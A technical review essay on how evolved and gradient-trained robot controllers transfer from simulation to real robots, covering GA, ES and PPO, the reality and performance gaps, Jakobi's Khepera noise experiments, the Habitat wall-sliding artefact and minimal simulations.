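# How evolved and gradient-trained controllers transfer to real robots and new environments

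## Evolved and gradient-trained controllers, and the gap between simulation and reality

A robot controller, or policy, is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. In most current work it is a neural network, and training it means finding good values for its weights. In one common benchmark, a simulated humanoid has to learn to walk. At every time step the network receives 376 numbers describing the state of the body and returns 17 joint torques. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) used a network of about 167,000 weights for this task.

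Researchers find those weights in two main ways. Evolutionary methods try out many slightly different networks and favour the ones that score well over a whole trial. Gradient-based reinforcement learning runs one network, estimates which of its actions led to higher reward, and adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely. Both usually train the controller in simulation, and it often does worse on the real robot. It is hard to establish which kind of controller loses less performance in the transfer, because studies that change the training method often also change the network, the simulator or the scoring.

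The main arguments for simulation are cost and safety. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) cites a project, RT-1, that needed 13 robots and 17 months to collect about 130,000 demonstrations. It also cites a 2022 study that simulated thousands of four-legged robots in parallel, trained them to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and then ran the controller on hardware. A simulated robot can also fall repeatedly without being damaged.

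### Three training methods, step by step

A genetic algorithm (GA) works on a population of networks. Such and colleagues kept theirs very simple on purpose. In one generation on the humanoid task, each of about 12,500 networks walks for five trials, and its average score is its fitness. The algorithm sorts the networks by fitness and keeps the best 625 as parents. It fills the next generation by repeatedly picking a parent at random and adding a small random number to every weight:

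θ′ = θ + σε

Here θ is the list of the parent's weights, ε is a list of draws from a standard normal distribution, and σ (0.00224) sets the size of the mutation. The best network passes into the next generation unchanged.

This procedure uses scores only to rank networks. A network that barely makes the top 625 is as likely as the winner to be the parent of any given child, and the algorithm uses no information about which actions made a network good. Learning this way takes many trials. The median run needed about 1,500 generations, or more than 90 million trials, to pass the score at which researchers count the humanoid task as solved. When fitness rests on few trials, a network can also score well by luck. On Atari games, where each network played once per generation, Such and colleagues gave the top ten another 30 games each before picking the best.

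An evolution strategy (ES) has a moving centre in place of a lasting population. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, described the version that now goes by the name OpenAI-ES. Each update starts from one weight vector θ. The algorithm draws n random vectors ε₁ to εₙ, runs a trial with each disturbed network θ + σεᵢ, and records the total return Fᵢ. Then it moves the centre, with α as the step size:

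θ_new = θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Salimans and colleagues tested every disturbance together with its mirror image, −ε, so that the update depends on which of the two did better. They also replaced the raw returns with ranks to stop one extreme score from dominating. Training uses the disturbed networks only to find the direction of the next step, and its final result is the network at the centre. Since each trial yields a single number, computers working in parallel exchange very little data, and 1,440 processor cores trained the humanoid to walk in ten minutes.

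*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which keeps the network's weights fixed during a trial and varies the actions. For each sensor reading, the network outputs the centre of a bell curve, and the motor command is drawn at random from that curve. In the paper's robot benchmark, each update begins by recording the state, action and reward at each of 2,048 time steps. A second network, the value function, predicts the future return from each state. An action's estimated advantage, A, is how much better or worse the outcome was than the value function predicted. Backpropagation then changes the weights to make actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

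A large change based on one batch of data can ruin a working controller, so PPO limits it. Let r be the probability of an action under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. PPO maximizes the average of

min(r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A)

where "clip" cuts r off at the two limits. Once a good action has become 20 per cent more likely, there is nothing to gain from pushing it further. With this safeguard the algorithm can go over the same data ten times in small batches of 64, or 320 gradient steps for every 2,048 steps of experience. The limit matters a good deal. On a scale where a random controller gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

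| | GA | OpenAI-ES | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies during training | Weights | Weights | Actions |
| Information used | Order of the total scores | Total score of each trial, usually as a rank | Reward at every step, plus predicted returns |
| Estimated gradient? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Best member of the population | Centre of the cloud | The updated network |

The third row needs some explanation, since people often describe evolution as the alternative to gradients. Salimans and colleagues derive their update as gradient ascent on a blurred score, which is the average return of all the disturbed networks around θ. ES and PPO both add noise, observe how the return changes, and estimate a slope from that, so neither needs derivatives of the simulated physics. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) gives a short proof that, with enough samples, the ES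 update approaches the textbook method of nudging the weights and measuring the change in score. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, point out that the nudges in ES are not meant to be tiny, and that the method does not aim at the slope for any single setting of the weights. The two positions are compatible because the blurred score and the ordinary score have nearly the same slope when σ is very small, while their slopes can differ as σ grows.

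In a maze experiment by Such and colleagues, ES got stuck near a narrow corridor in eight of ten runs, which the researchers had never seen happen to a population-based GA. They attribute this to ES following the average performance of its cloud of disturbed copies. If most copies crash into the walls, the average falls even when the best copy gets through, whereas a GA keeps that best copy. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, in *Evolution Strategies for Direct Policy Search*, used another method, CMA-ES, which learns the shape of the cloud as well as its centre and relies on the ranking of the samples. A finding about one "evolved" controller therefore need not hold for another. OpenAI-ES is in some respects closer to PPO than to a GA, and Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, compared OpenAI-ES and PPO because they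 considered them the most similar methods of the two families.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, for example in how bodies move or in what sensors report. The performance gap is the difference it makes to one particular controller π:

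performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

J is the controller's expected return, in simulation and in reality respectively. Two controllers from the same simulator face the same reality gap when they run on the same robot, but their performance gaps may be very different. If the training algorithm affects transfer, the effect should appear in the performance gap. Aljalbout and colleagues add that no simulator can copy reality exactly, but that a controller can still transfer successfully if it tolerates the differences.

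The formula can give a worse controller a smaller performance gap. A controller that scores 50 both in simulation and on the robot has a gap of zero, while one that falls from 100 to 70 has a gap of 30 but still performs better on the robot. The real score therefore needs to be reported with the gap. Aljalbout and colleagues also describe a correlation coefficient between simulated and real performance, computed over several controllers. When it is low, the ranking of training methods in simulation is a poor guide to their ranking on the robot.

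Part of the performance gap arises because training can lead a controller to exploit the simulator's mistakes. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) lists three such mistakes: objects that pass into each other, spurious pushes from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. Nick Jakobi's 1990s work on simulator noise addressed this problem, as does domain randomization, which trains a controller across many altered simulators.

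Surveys classify the possible changes differently, but four kinds are enough for comparing controllers. A change in dynamics means the same command produces a different motion, because the floor is slippery, a motor responds late, or a draining battery reduces motor torque. New terrain also counts as a change in dynamics. A change in sensing means the same situation produces different readings. Real sensor noise often depends on the robot's state and persists from one moment to the next, whereas many simulators add independent noise of fixed size.

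A change in task alters the goal, the reward or the robot's starting situations, and it can go unnoticed. The Shanghai team gives the example of a simulator that counts a part as inserted when it reaches the right depth, although it would not hold in a real fixture. A change in body alters the limbs, sensors or motors. The old network may then be unusable without some translation, because the number of inputs or outputs no longer fits.

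Moving a controller from simulation to a real robot usually changes dynamics and sensing at the same time. Testing it in the training simulator with lower gravity changes only one thing, so the results are easier to interpret, but success is weaker evidence about real robots. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) recommends reporting the gaps in observation, dynamics and actuation separately, along with the amount of real-world adaptation allowed.

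That last item separates two kinds of transfer. In zero-shot transfer, the controller runs in the new setting with no further training there. He and Xu define this as an adaptation budget of zero, where the budget covers demonstrations, interactions, computing and human time in the new setting. In the other kind, the controller gets some practice or correction on the robot, and it should be compared with a controller that had the same budget on the robot but no training in simulation. A zero-shot controller can still change its behaviour as it runs. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot whose network estimates the ground and load conditions from its recent movements and adapts within a fraction of a second. According to the Shanghai team, legged robots now routinely walk using controllers trained entirely in simulation, while transfer in manipulation typically involves some real data.

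### Four meanings of "robust"

When Salimans and colleagues called ES robust, they meant that it trains well without much tuning. They used one set of hyperparameters (the settings of the training algorithm) for all Atari games and another for all the robot tasks, where only one on-off setting varied between tasks. OpenAI's blog post *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) reports, for example, that ES learned Pong about equally fast at all four values tried for frame-skip, which sets how often the controller makes a decision. Schulman and colleagues use "robust" in the same sense when they argue for PPO.

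Heidrich-Meisner and Igel tested this kind of robustness on a cart that has to balance two poles, using a controller with only six weights. When they varied the initial step size of CMA-ES from 0.001 to 50, it solved the task in 141 to 245 of 500 runs. The natural actor-critic, a gradient method, solved it in at most 2 of 500 runs under any settings, though it was very efficient when it started close to a solution. Randomly guessing the weights solved the task in up to 191 runs, so the result reflects the awkwardness of the task as much as the merits of evolution. Every trial began from the same position in the same simulator, so the experiment measures how reliably training succeeds but doesn't test how the finished controller would cope with a heavier pole.

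More recent evidence points the same way. *Evolution Strategies for Deep RL pretraining* (2026) reports that PPO learned one running task 20 times faster than ES but failed to converge on two others, Hopper and Walker2d, while ES was slow but repeatable. However, Schulman and colleagues had included both of those tasks in a benchmark where PPO beat its rivals on almost every task. The failures were therefore probably due more to the settings than to PPO being unable to learn the tasks, which is itself a form of sensitivity to hyperparameters.

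The word can also refer to how much of its score a network keeps when someone adds random noise to its weights. ES trains with such noise, so there is reason to expect its networks to tolerate it. That tolerance may not help on a slippery floor, because a random change to the weights and a change in friction need not alter the robot's motion in similar ways.

A controller can also be robust to sensor noise, meaning that it keeps working when its readings become unreliable but its weights and the world stay the same. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel also write of robustness to noise, but they mainly mean noise in the scores during training, which does less damage to a ranking of controllers than to an estimate of a gradient. Finally, "robust" can mean that a finished controller keeps working in a changed world. This last sense bears directly on transfer, and evidence for the other kinds of robustness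 supports it only indirectly.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison of training methods first requires matching networks, including their inputs and outputs. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel warned that evolutionary and standard reinforcement-learning methods usually search different spaces, which can strongly bias a comparison. Salimans and colleagues gave ES and their gradient method, TRPO, identical networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. But on the hopping and swimming tasks, they let ES choose each action from ten fixed levels because it otherwise explored too little. *Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization* (2026), which compares CMA-ES with PPO on a modular robot with eight joints, notes that a common benchmark body with the same number of motors supplies 105 observations, which may widen the reality gap. If one controller receives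 many more observations than the other, a difference in transfer may be due to the inputs rather than the training method.

Comparisons should also train both methods with the same variation in the simulator. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PPO controllers that trained for 30 million steps in one fixed environment. Their training scores rose steadily, but they did poorly when mass, friction or gravity changed, and domain randomization improved the results. An evolved controller trained in a varied simulator would probably beat the fixed-environment PPO controller, but because of the variation rather than the evolutionary method.

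Equal computing is harder to define. ES needed between 0.3 and 7.9 times as many simulated time steps as TRPO to match its final performance, depending on the task. But ES needs no backpropagation, which Salimans and colleagues estimate saves about two thirds of the computation per trial, and it is easy to spread over many machines. Which method comes out ahead can depend on whether computing is measured in simulated steps, processor hours or elapsed time, so a careful study reports more than one of these measures.

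Competing methods should also be tuned equally. Such and colleagues chose their Atari settings from 36 candidates that they tried on six games, and a rival method run on default values would not have had the same chance to do well. Repeated runs are also important because one lucky random seed can decide a close comparison. He and Xu graded 185 claims about transfer in robotics. In 145 of them the comparison isolated the thing transferred, but only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition.

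The reward function is the hardest condition to equalize in a comparison, because giving both methods the same reward can be unfair. Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019), in *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, found that rewards designed for reinforcement learning do not necessarily suit evolution strategies, and vice versa. They concluded that earlier comparisons were biased toward one side or the other. Milano and Nolfi later found that reinforcement-learning algorithms also differ in which rewards suit them, and argued for fitting the reward to the algorithm. But if only one algorithm's reward penalizes jerky movement, for example, its controller may transfer better because of the reward rather than the algorithm. A study can guard against this confusion by training each method under both rewards and judging all the controllers by one separate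 measure, such as distance walked without a fall.

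## How evolved controllers come to rely on a simulator's errors

An evolutionary algorithm keeps or discards each controller according to a score computed by the simulator. If a mistake in the simulated physics lets one controller score higher than the rest, that controller leaves more offspring, and later generations get better at exploiting the mistake. A regularity that holds in the simulator but not in the real world is a simulator artefact. Because selection depends only on the score, it favours a controller that exploits an artefact as readily as one whose skill would work on a real robot.

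*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, includes several such cases. In one, errors in the simulated physics could build up when bodies moved fast, and some creatures evolved to exploit these errors by quickly twitching small body parts. After the researchers patched the bug, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. In another case, the size of the simulator's time step depended on the creature's body, and creatures evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a large time step. Researchers often did not know that a bug existed until creatures had evolved to exploit it.

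These creatures never had to work outside the simulation. In 1992, the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that controllers which do well in simulation would almost certainly "completely fail" on real machines. Real sensors give at best a fuzzy approximation of what they appear to measure, and the dynamics of real machines are very hard to simulate. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) quotes his warning at length. Jakobi and colleagues took it seriously, though they suspected that Brooks was thinking of robots less tidy than the one they used.

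By 1995 several teams had tried to transfer controllers from simulation to real robots, and Jakobi and colleagues reviewed the results. Stefano Nolfi and two co-workers evolved controllers in a simulation built from sampled sensor readings. The behaviour transferred badly, but a few more generations of evolution on the real robot repaired it. Mondada and Verschure trained a network in simulation with a learning algorithm instead of evolution. Their real robot behaved similarly to the simulated one but far less robustly, which Jakobi and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of noise in the simulation. Two other transfers went better. Yamauchi and Beer evolved a controller that recognized landmarks by sonar almost as well on the robot as in simulation, and Thompson had considerable success with evolved hardware controllers even though the sonar model was crude. These transfers differed in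 several ways at once, so the reasons for success or failure were hard to isolate.

### The Khepera experiment

Jakobi and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that varied only the simulator's noise. Their robot was the Khepera, a two-wheeled cylinder 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors that can also measure ambient light. They recorded how the real sensors and wheels responded and fitted a mathematical model to the measurements. The model included what they judged important, such as the distance from a sensor to the nearest object, and left out the rest, such as the object's height.

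They set two tasks. For obstacle avoidance, the robot had to cover ground in a square arena with 50-centimetre sides and four cardboard cylinders. The fitness function was

F = V(1 − √D)

where V is the normalized sum of the wheel speeds over the trial. D measures how far the robot's turning favoured one side: left and right turns cancel out, so a robot that turns both ways loses less. For light seeking, the robot started at one end of a larger arena, facing a random direction, and had to reach a desk lamp near the other end. Fitness was 1 divided by the sum of the squared distances to the lamp, so approaching quickly paid off.

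A genetic algorithm evolved small recurrent networks, typically of 10 to 12 neurons, in a population of 64. Each run lasted 1,000 fitness evaluations, and each evaluation averaged fitness over two trials of 20 simulated seconds. Each run used one of three noise levels in the simulator: no noise, noise of the size measured on the real robot, or noise with twice that standard deviation. Five runs at each noise level in each of the two tasks made thirty runs in all.

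Jakobi and colleagues then ran the evolved networks on the real Khepera and gave each one two marks out of 10. The correspondence mark measured how closely the real behaviour matched the simulated behaviour. The quality mark measured how robust and close to ideal the behaviour was in repeated tests in simulation.

| Task | Noise in simulator | Correspondence, run by run | Mean correspondence | Mean quality in simulation |
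|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | None | 8, 7, 5, 7, 4 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | As measured | 8, 9, 7, 9, 7 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | Double | 8, 8, 5, 6, 7 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Light seeking | None | 4, 6, 8, 4, 6 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Light seeking | As measured | 8, 6, 9, 6, 10 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | Double | 2, 6, 7, 6, 6 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

Realistic noise gave higher average correspondence scores than either no noise or double noise in both tasks, by 1.2 to 2.4 points. With only five runs per condition, a t-test on the individual marks shows no significant advantage at the 5 per cent level in either task alone. Over both tasks together, the advantage is about two points against either alternative, which chance alone would be unlikely to produce. The data do not show whether too much noise is better or worse than none. Double noise scored slightly higher than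 no noise in obstacle avoidance and slightly lower in light seeking, but the light-seeking result depends on a single run that scored 2. Without that run, the double-noise average would rise from 5.4 to 6.25, above the noise-free average.

The marks were also subjective, and two of the markers, Husbands and Harvey, had argued for realistic noise before the experiment. The team considered scoring the runs objectively but could not see how. The written remarks on each run are less likely to reflect generous marking, because they describe which way the behaviour changed. On the real robot, seven of the ten networks from noise-free simulators moved more noisily, and nine of the ten from double-noise simulators became less noisy or less responsive.

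A controller can have high correspondence, or a small performance gap, without performing well. One light seeker scored 10 for correspondence but only 5 for quality. The experiment did not separately score how well the real robot did its task. It therefore gives fair evidence that the wrong amount of noise makes a simulator worse at predicting what an evolved controller will do on this robot, but only indirect evidence about how well the controller will perform.

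Quality in simulation was also highest with realistic noise, which Jakobi and colleagues suggest is because each network was evaluated in two trials. Without noise, evolution tends to find brittle strategies that score extremely well from some starting positions and extremely badly from others, and such a strategy can survive if both trials happen to start from positions that suit it. With double noise, the same network can get very different scores in two identical evaluations, so selection depends partly on chance. They consider it a coincidence that the same noise level was best for both quality and correspondence.

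### Two controllers that failed on the robot

One of the obstacle avoiders from the noise-free simulator relied on exact turns. Without noise, the simulated robot reacts identically whenever it meets the same situation. This one turned exactly ninety degrees each time, so it could circle the room indefinitely on the same path and score well. The network did not detect objects on one side of the robot, but this did not lower its score because the path never changed.

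The evolved strategy depended on an artefact of the simulator, its perfect repeatability. On the real Khepera, each turn was slightly different, so the robot could not settle into the repeating circuit, though it still drove and turned roughly as it had in simulation. Away from that circuit, it ran into objects on the side where it could not detect them.

A light seeker from the double-noise simulator failed for the opposite reason. It had a light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the wheel on the other side. This is a standard way to steer toward a light, because a lamp on the left speeds up the right wheel and turns the robot left. But the sensors were arranged so that both were only just lit when the robot faced the lamp directly. The network sorted readings into bands, and readings this weak fell into the lowest band, which gave the wheels no forward drive, so the robot would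 stop making progress.

In the double-noise simulator, random fluctuations occasionally pushed both readings out of the lowest band at once, and the robot drove forward. The behaviour looked jittery but close to optimal, and scored 7 for quality. The real sensors fluctuated too little for this to work, so the real robot jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly and sometimes backed away into the rear wall. This was the run that scored 2 for correspondence.

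The second failure counts against the common rule of thumb that too much noise is safer than too little, because noise is part of the simulator and a controller can come to depend on it. The Khepera averages also do not consistently favour double noise over no noise. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, had summarized the research of the time as showing that the rule holds, because learning algorithms may take advantage of spurious regularities.

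Simulated noise can also match real noise in size but not in how it is correlated between sensors. Simulators of the period usually gave each sensor independent noise. Meeden placed two real light sensors an inch apart, on separate batteries, and recorded them for a minute. Their readings were 85 per cent correlated with a bulb two feet away, 98 per cent in a room with the shades drawn and the lights off, and 5 per cent with the bulb one foot away. A controller evolved with independent noise could learn to cancel most of it by averaging neighbouring sensors, which would work less well on a robot whose sensor noise is correlated.

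Meeden tested this with a Khepera that turned on the spot to face a light. One simulator used 5 per cent independent noise. The other used the same total, with 3 per cent shared by all the sensors and 2 per cent independent. In both cases fitness fell sharply when the best networks moved to the real robot. It fell somewhat less with shared noise, but the difference was not significant over ten repetitions. A significant difference appeared only after further evolution on the real robot, when networks from the shared-noise simulator reached a fitness of 0.795 and the others reached 0.763. When Meeden doubled the total noise, the two models performed about equally. The benefit was small, but it shows that the structure of the noise can matter as well as the amount. Jakobi's later work instead varied features of the simulator from trial to trial so that no successful controller could depend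 on them.

### The same problem in gradient-trained controllers

Controllers can come to rely on a simulator's errors without mutation or a population. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) states that any optimization method will automatically exploit the imperfections of a physics simulator, and it describes part of the problem mathematically. Suppose ten controllers would all score 50 on the real robot, but the simulator's errors randomly raise or lower each simulated score by 10 points. At least one controller will almost certainly score 60 in simulation. Whatever method is used to pick the highest scorer, we should expect that controller to score 10 points lower on the robot.

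In the general case, let ξ stand for physical properties such as mass and friction, and let J(θ, ξ) be the expected return of a controller with weights θ in a world with those properties. Training uses n simulated worlds and maximizes the average return over them, Ĵₙ(θ). Muratore and colleagues define the simulation optimization bias as

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0

with both maxima taken over all possible θ. The first term is the score that training appears to achieve, and the second is the best score that any controller can really achieve on average. The bias cannot be negative, because the truly best controller is always among the candidates. The winner on the sample scores at least as much on that sample as the truly best controller does, and so at least as much on average. The expected bias does not grow as n increases, which is one argument for training in many simulated worlds.

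This result holds for both a genetic algorithm and PPO, but it assumes that the real world comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. The formula doesn't account for a mistake that every version of the simulator shares, such as a wrong rule for collisions.

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found a mistake of this sort in Habitat, a simulator for indoor robot navigation. They trained nine agents in 72 scanned buildings, for 500 million steps each, using a distributed version of PPO. Each agent received camera or depth images and the location of a goal, and at each step could turn left or right by 30 degrees, move forward by 25 centimetres, or stop. To succeed, it had to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal.

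When an agent in Habitat drove into a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall. The simulator measured the distance as a straight line from the start of the step to its end, even if that line passed through the wall, so agents could cut corners and finish with measured paths shorter than the shortest possible route. A real robot's bumper sensors force it to stop on contact.

To measure the effect, Kadian and colleagues scanned a real room in three arrangements of cardboard obstacles and loaded the scans into the simulator Habitat. In each arrangement, every agent made the same five journeys three times in simulation and three times on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. Half of the 810 runs were on the robot, and these took about 40 hours. With the simulator set up much as it had been for a public competition in 2019, nearly every agent succeeded almost all the time in simulation, but success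 rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.18 for success rate and 0.603 for SPL, a score that combines success with the directness of the path.

Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off, and with eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements. The simulator matched reality best with sliding off and no movement noise. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL. Of the 36 pairs of agents, the number whose order by SPL changed between simulation and reality fell from nine to five. As in the Khepera work, adding noise did not automatically help. The noise model was based on measurements of a robot, but it apparently did not fit the one in this study.

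The new correlations are probably somewhat optimistic, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine agents on which they reported the result. More importantly, they did not retrain the agents, so the correction made the simulator better at predicting how well existing controllers transfer but did not improve their real scores.

The individual results also don't fully fit the explanation that the agents learned to cheat and then failed. Only three of the nine had trained with sliding on. When Kadian and colleagues switched sliding off in a large set of simulated buildings, those three lost an average of 0.27 in SPL, against 0.17 for the six that had trained without it. This suggests that the three had learned to depend on sliding, though the other six also gained from it when it was available. On the real robot, the three scored higher, averaging 0.61 against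 0.55 for the six. These averages don't support Kadian and colleagues' claim that policies which exploit sliding fail disastrously in the real world. But the agents that trained without sliding had also trained with movement noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding.

Training noise can discourage some simulator artefacts but not others. The ninety-degree turner relied on an exact turn, which fails with the slightest disturbance, so PPO's random actions would probably have made that strategy hard to find even in a noise-free simulator. The wall sliders' strategy tolerates considerable imprecision, so random actions during training do not remove its advantage, and the direct fix is to change the collision rule. If evolution and gradient methods pick up different artefacts, the difference may lie mainly in the fragile ones, and it would depend on how much noise each method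 adds during training.

More accurate simulators do not necessarily remove the problem. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined a neural network trained to simulate how a four-legged robot will move next. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of it on new data and trained a walking controller inside each. All 18 copies predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced controllers that failed in a separate physics simulator. No test involved a real robot. Part of the difficulty is that the learned simulator detects falls only through its own fall predictor, and the recordings available to Singh contained no falls. Average accuracy on recorded walking is also weak evidence of accuracy in the unusual states that a controller may reach during training.

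Simulator errors can also count against a good controller. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a simulated can whose speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in one physics step, while the robot was not touching it. The robot had placed the can correctly, but the benchmark recorded a failure. In training, an error like this would steer both evolutionary and gradient-based algorithms away from behaviour that works on a real robot.

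A drop in performance on the real robot is therefore weak evidence that a controller was exploiting its simulator. Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, tested a system that searches a building for a named object. It succeeded in 45.5 per cent of 66 real trials, compared with 53.9 per cent in simulation. The likely causes they list include glass walls that the robot could not detect, a depth camera with a short usable range, and a mismatch between the system's list of room types and the building. The simulation lacked these features of the real setting, so they could lower the success rate without any exploitation in training. To show that a controller relies on an artefact, researchers have to change that one feature and see whether the score falls, as Kadian and colleagues did with sliding, or trace the behaviour through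 the network, as Jakobi and colleagues did with the light seeker.

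## Jakobi's minimal simulations and trial-to-trial variation

If a controller can come to depend on any feature of a simulator, including its noise, then a safe simulator seems to need an accurate model of everything the controller might use. Matarić and Cliff argued in 1996 that this approach would not scale to more complicated robots and tasks, because the simulators would either run too slowly to beat evolution on a real robot or take more time to design than they saved. Evolution on real robots was already slow. Matarić and Cliff cite a Khepera that took 65 hours to evolve collision-free driving.

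Jakobi (1997) proposed a way around this problem in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*. He argued that a simulator can be crude and leave out most of the world if the right parts of it vary randomly from trial to trial, by the right amount. He called these fast, simple simulators minimal simulations.

### The argument

In 1995, Jakobi and his co-authors judged success by how closely a robot's real behaviour resembled its simulated behaviour. In 1997, Jakobi instead says that a controller has crossed the reality gap if it reliably does its task on the real robot, even if it moves differently there. This new definition concerns the real score rather than the performance gap.

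His next premise is that every simulator models only some features of the world, and models those inaccurately. The omissions do no harm if the controller doesn't use the missing features. A robot that senses only by sonar, for example, doesn't need a simulator that models colour.

The designer therefore picks a small set of interactions between the robot and its surroundings that is sufficient for the task, which Jakobi calls the base set. It might include how the wheels respond to motor signals and how the infrared sensors respond to a nearby wall. The program also has to fill in many other details to make a complete world, which Jakobi calls the implementation aspects. These have no basis in reality, but a controller can still come to depend on them.

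A single sensor reading can have both a base set aspect and an implementation aspect. Suppose the designer knows only that a sensor pointing in a certain direction returns a value between 0 and 13. That range belongs to the base set. But the simulation has to return a particular value, perhaps 7 every time or a new random number at each step. Unless the real sensor produces its values the same way, that choice is an implementation aspect.

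Jakobi calls a controller base set exclusive if it relies only on the base set. If the simulator modeled the base set perfectly, such a controller would encounter no relevant difference between the simulator and the real world. Since no model is perfect, the controller must also be base set robust, meaning that it tolerates errors in the model of the base set. Controllers that constantly correct their course tend to tolerate these errors better than those that carry out a fixed sequence of movements.

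Jakobi argues that a controller with both properties will transfer. A controller that depends on an implementation aspect might also work, if the real world happens to resemble the simulator in that respect, but he expects most such controllers to fail. His last premise is that random variation between trials can make evolution produce both properties:

| | Base set | Implementation aspects |
|---|---|---|
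| Contents | Interactions that the designer models on purpose | Everything else the simulator has to fill in |
| Variation between trials | Small, but enough to cover the model's likely errors | So large that no controller can rely on them |
| Intended result | Controllers tolerate errors in the model | Controllers ignore simulator artefacts |

The radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis is that controllers that score well on every trial in such a simulator will also work on the real robot, however inaccurate the simulator is. But a less accurate simulator needs more variation between trials, which makes it harder for evolution to find a controller that scores well on all of them.

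Jakobi became slightly more cautious about this conclusion during 1997. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, a draft from March of that year, Jakobi (1997) wrote that reliably fit controllers are "guaranteed to cross the reality gap". In the published article, he claimed only that variation can, in practice, prevent controllers that depend on implementation aspects from scoring reliably.

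### Why the variation comes between trials

Jakobi advises against relying only on heavy noise to mask everything outside the base set, because a controller can come to depend on noise that is always there, as the double-noise light seeker of Jakobi and colleagues did. If some trials had been quieter, that robot would have made little progress in them and scored badly. Real sensors are noisy, so Jakobi keeps some noise within each trial but varies its level between trials.

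A simple example shows how this affects selection. Suppose a controller's fitness is its average score over several trials. A shortcut scores 1 when a certain artefact is present and 0 when it is absent. An honest strategy, which ignores the artefact, always scores 0.8. If the artefact is present in a fraction p of trials, the shortcut's expected score is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

The shortcut therefore wins on average only if the artefact is present in more than 80 per cent of trials. In a simulator that never changes, the artefact is always present and selection favours the shortcut. If the designer includes the artefact in half the trials at random, the shortcut averages 0.5 and loses.

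Now suppose the artefact instead switches on and off during every trial, and the shortcut needs it only for a moment. The controller can wait until the artefact appears, so the shortcut scores 1 in every trial and wins again, even if the artefact is present only half the total time.

Each controller also needs enough trials. If each trial has a 50 per cent chance of containing the artefact, the shortcut beats the honest strategy half the time with one trial and a quarter of the time with two. With ten trials it wins only about 1 per cent of the time, because the artefact has to be present in at least nine of them. Retesting the survivors removes more of those that succeeded by luck.

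Variation doesn't rule out every use of an artefact. A more complicated controller could check whether the artefact was present, take the shortcut if it was, and otherwise follow the honest strategy. Its average would be p + 0.8(1 − p), which is above 0.8 if p is above zero. This controller might still transfer, since it would follow the honest strategy on the real robot unless something there falsely triggered the check. Jakobi argues that if an aspect varies enough, ignoring it will be much easier to evolve than exploiting it. This is plausible, but how much easier must depend on the task and the network.

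The example doesn't depend on mutation or a population. PPO also maximizes an average return, so varied trials should discourage the shortcut there too. If Jakobi's argument is right, the protection comes from the training conditions and isn't specific to evolution. He saw no reason why other kinds of engineering could not adapt his techniques. *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation* (2025) describes training controllers for teams of real robots with reinforcement learning in deliberately simplified simulators.

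### The T-maze

Jakobi first tested the method on a task that requires memory. A Khepera robot drives down a corridor toward a T-junction and passes a light shining from one side. At the junction, it has to turn toward the side the light came from.

The simulator consisted of about 300 lines of C code and two look-up tables. One table held 72 numbers for the robot's movement in each of 36 directions. The other held 80 numbers for the rough distances from eight sensors to the walls of a corridor at ten orientations.

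The program replaced the T-maze with two corridors. The Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimetres, so almost everywhere in a T-maze the robot senses the same thing as it would in an endless straight corridor. The simulated robot drove down the first corridor for a set distance. The program then turned it by 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of the second, where it faced a wall with open space to the left and right, as it would at a real junction.

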